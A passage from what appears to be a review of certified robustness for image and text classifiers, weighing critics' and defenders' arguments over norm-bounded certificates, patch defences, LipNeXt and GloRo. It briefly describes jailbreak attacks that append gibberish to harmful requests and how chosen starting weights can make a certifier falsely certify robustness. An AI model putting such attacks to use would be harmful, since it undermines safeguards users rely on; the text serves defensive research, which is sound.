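| Brightness or rotation | one number | noise on that number |
| L2 change to a picture in LipSim | all values, within a small total length | the Lipschitz bound |
| L∞ 1/255 on small pictures | all values, by one grey level each | boxes that stay small |

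Certificates for separate perturbations do not cover those perturbations combined. A sticker and a slight increase in brightness might each be certified alone, but no row of the table covers a sticker on a slightly brighter photograph. Certifying a combination takes a new proof, and an attacker needs only one combination that nobody has certified.

Text certificates also cover only a defined set of changes, usually word changes such as replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list. CluCERT, published in December 2025, is a recent example for language models. Twenty words with five options each give about 10¹⁴ sentences, too many to test one by one. Other certificates cover changes up to a given edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements. Neither kind covers every attack on language models. Mangal and colleagues mention attacks that append gibberish to a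 harmful request, which goes beyond swapping synonyms and may exceed a small edit distance.

### The case that certificates do not give security

Critics start from the attacker's goals. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) says that anyone who studies a threat model for security reasons must give at least one realistic example of a system and an attacker that fit it. Threat models based on small norm balls often fail this test. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that malware does not have to resemble a harmless program, as long as the detector misses it. Similarly, someone who uploads a copyrighted picture can visibly rotate or distort it to avoid detection.

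Mangal and colleagues defend certification but concede that the norm-bounded attacker is unrealistic, because real attackers may make larger changes and many of them cannot set every pixel value exactly. They also acknowledge that practitioners deploy vulnerable models anyway and that few use certified defences.

Cullen and colleagues add that a certificate may help an attacker. It identifies a region where the label does not change, so a search for adversarial examples can skip it. They conclude that only people with trusted access should see certificates. Withholding certificates matters most when attackers can only query the system, because an attacker who knows the whole network, which is the usual assumption in certification, could compute the radius anyway.

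Their broader worry is security theatre, in which a company that buys a "guaranteed" classifier may neglect other protection even though the guarantee covers only one kind of change. They draw an analogy to differential privacy, where guarantees can turn into advertising, but they present no study of how certificate users behave. They also want comparisons that a buyer could use, including computing time, memory and performance on relevant data. The existing verification competition, VNN-COMP, fixes the hardware and code for such comparisons but covers only bound-propagation methods.

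Cullen and colleagues' strongest argument is that wrong labels can have certificates too, because a change larger than the certified radius may move a picture well inside the region of a wrong class. They conclude that a certificate does not distinguish clean pictures from attacked ones, and that only a missing certificate gives reliable information.

### The case for certifying anyway

The defenders reply that an attack within the certified radius cannot have changed the label. Suppose a system certifies the label of a received picture at radius ε. If an attacker moved the picture by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the received one, so the system must give it the same label. Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker known to stay within the radius, so the two sides mostly disagree about which attackers are plausible.

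Mangal and colleagues, who include the developers of GloRo networks, state the conditions under which certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under every attack of size ε, including future ones. Images with different labels must be at least 2ε apart, and an image's true label must not change within ε of it. But the limit is an average over images like those in the test set, and images from a new camera or country may differ.

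A better attack cannot overturn a valid proof, but faulty code can make a certificate wrong, as in the GloRo program. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) shows that an attacker who chooses a network's starting weights could make that program certify pictures that are not robust, even after robust training. Someone could then publish the network online with a false claim of robustness. The paper's remedy is a certifier that is formally proved correct and avoids ordinary floating-point arithmetic. This makes the defenders' claim more credible, at least for users who run such a certifier themselves.

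Mangal and colleagues also call small-norm stability a minimum requirement. They argue that if a meaningless change alters a label, the classifier relies on something irrelevant to the object, and no one should trust it with safety, whatever other attacks exist. This is persuasive as a standard for a classifier's quality, and it applies even if attackers don't keep their changes within the norm.

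They go further and call norm-bounded robustness the bedrock for other kinds. This is true of the methods, since smoothing over brightness uses the same theorem as smoothing over pixel values, but it is less convincing for the classifiers. PatchCleanser's certificate doesn't require a network to be stable under faint changes to the whole image, so a network can be certified against patches and still fail against those changes.

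The last argument is that certificates can be useful within larger systems. A program can try to certify every picture it receives and defer to a person or a second sensor when it fails. Mangal and colleagues cite work on vision-controlled machines in which more accurate perception allowed stronger safety proofs for the whole machine. In that work, robustly trained networks were also more accurate on the inputs where they were stable.

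Such a system needs a fast certifier and a fallback that can handle the volume of rejected inputs. With the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt at 36/255, it would reject 15.8% of ordinary ImageNet photographs even though the model labels them correctly, plus any misclassified photographs it can't certify. An attacker could increase that share. Certification therefore suits a system that can stop or ask for help better than one that must always act.

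### What the 2021 problem list asked for

Hendrycks and colleagues ask for better certificates in one sentence of their robustness agenda. Most of their other requests under adversarial robustness concern attackers and defences outside the usual norm-ball setting. The table compares the main requests with the certified results described here.

| Request in 2021 | What certification has contributed |
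|---|---|
| Better certificates | large gains on ImageNet at small L2 radii |
| Robustness to visible attacks | patches of known size and some transformations |
| Robustness to attacks not specified in advance | no direct guarantee |
| Defences against attackers with few or no queries | guarantees hold, but gain nothing from the restriction |
| Use of several sensors | none in these results |
| Defences that adapt during use | none in these results |
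| Detection of adversarial anomalies | certified detection of patches |
| More data and better architectures | generated images, BRONet and LipNeXt |

Certification research has made the most progress on the request closest to its existing work. The current proofs apply to a fixed classifier, so one that adapts during use would need a new proof after each update.

Unspecified attacks are harder still to address, because every certificate covers only a set of changes specified in advance. Training for certified robustness may also help against other attacks, and Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that norm-bounded robustness sometimes carries over to them. But researchers can establish that benefit only by testing, so it is as open to doubt as any other unproven defence.
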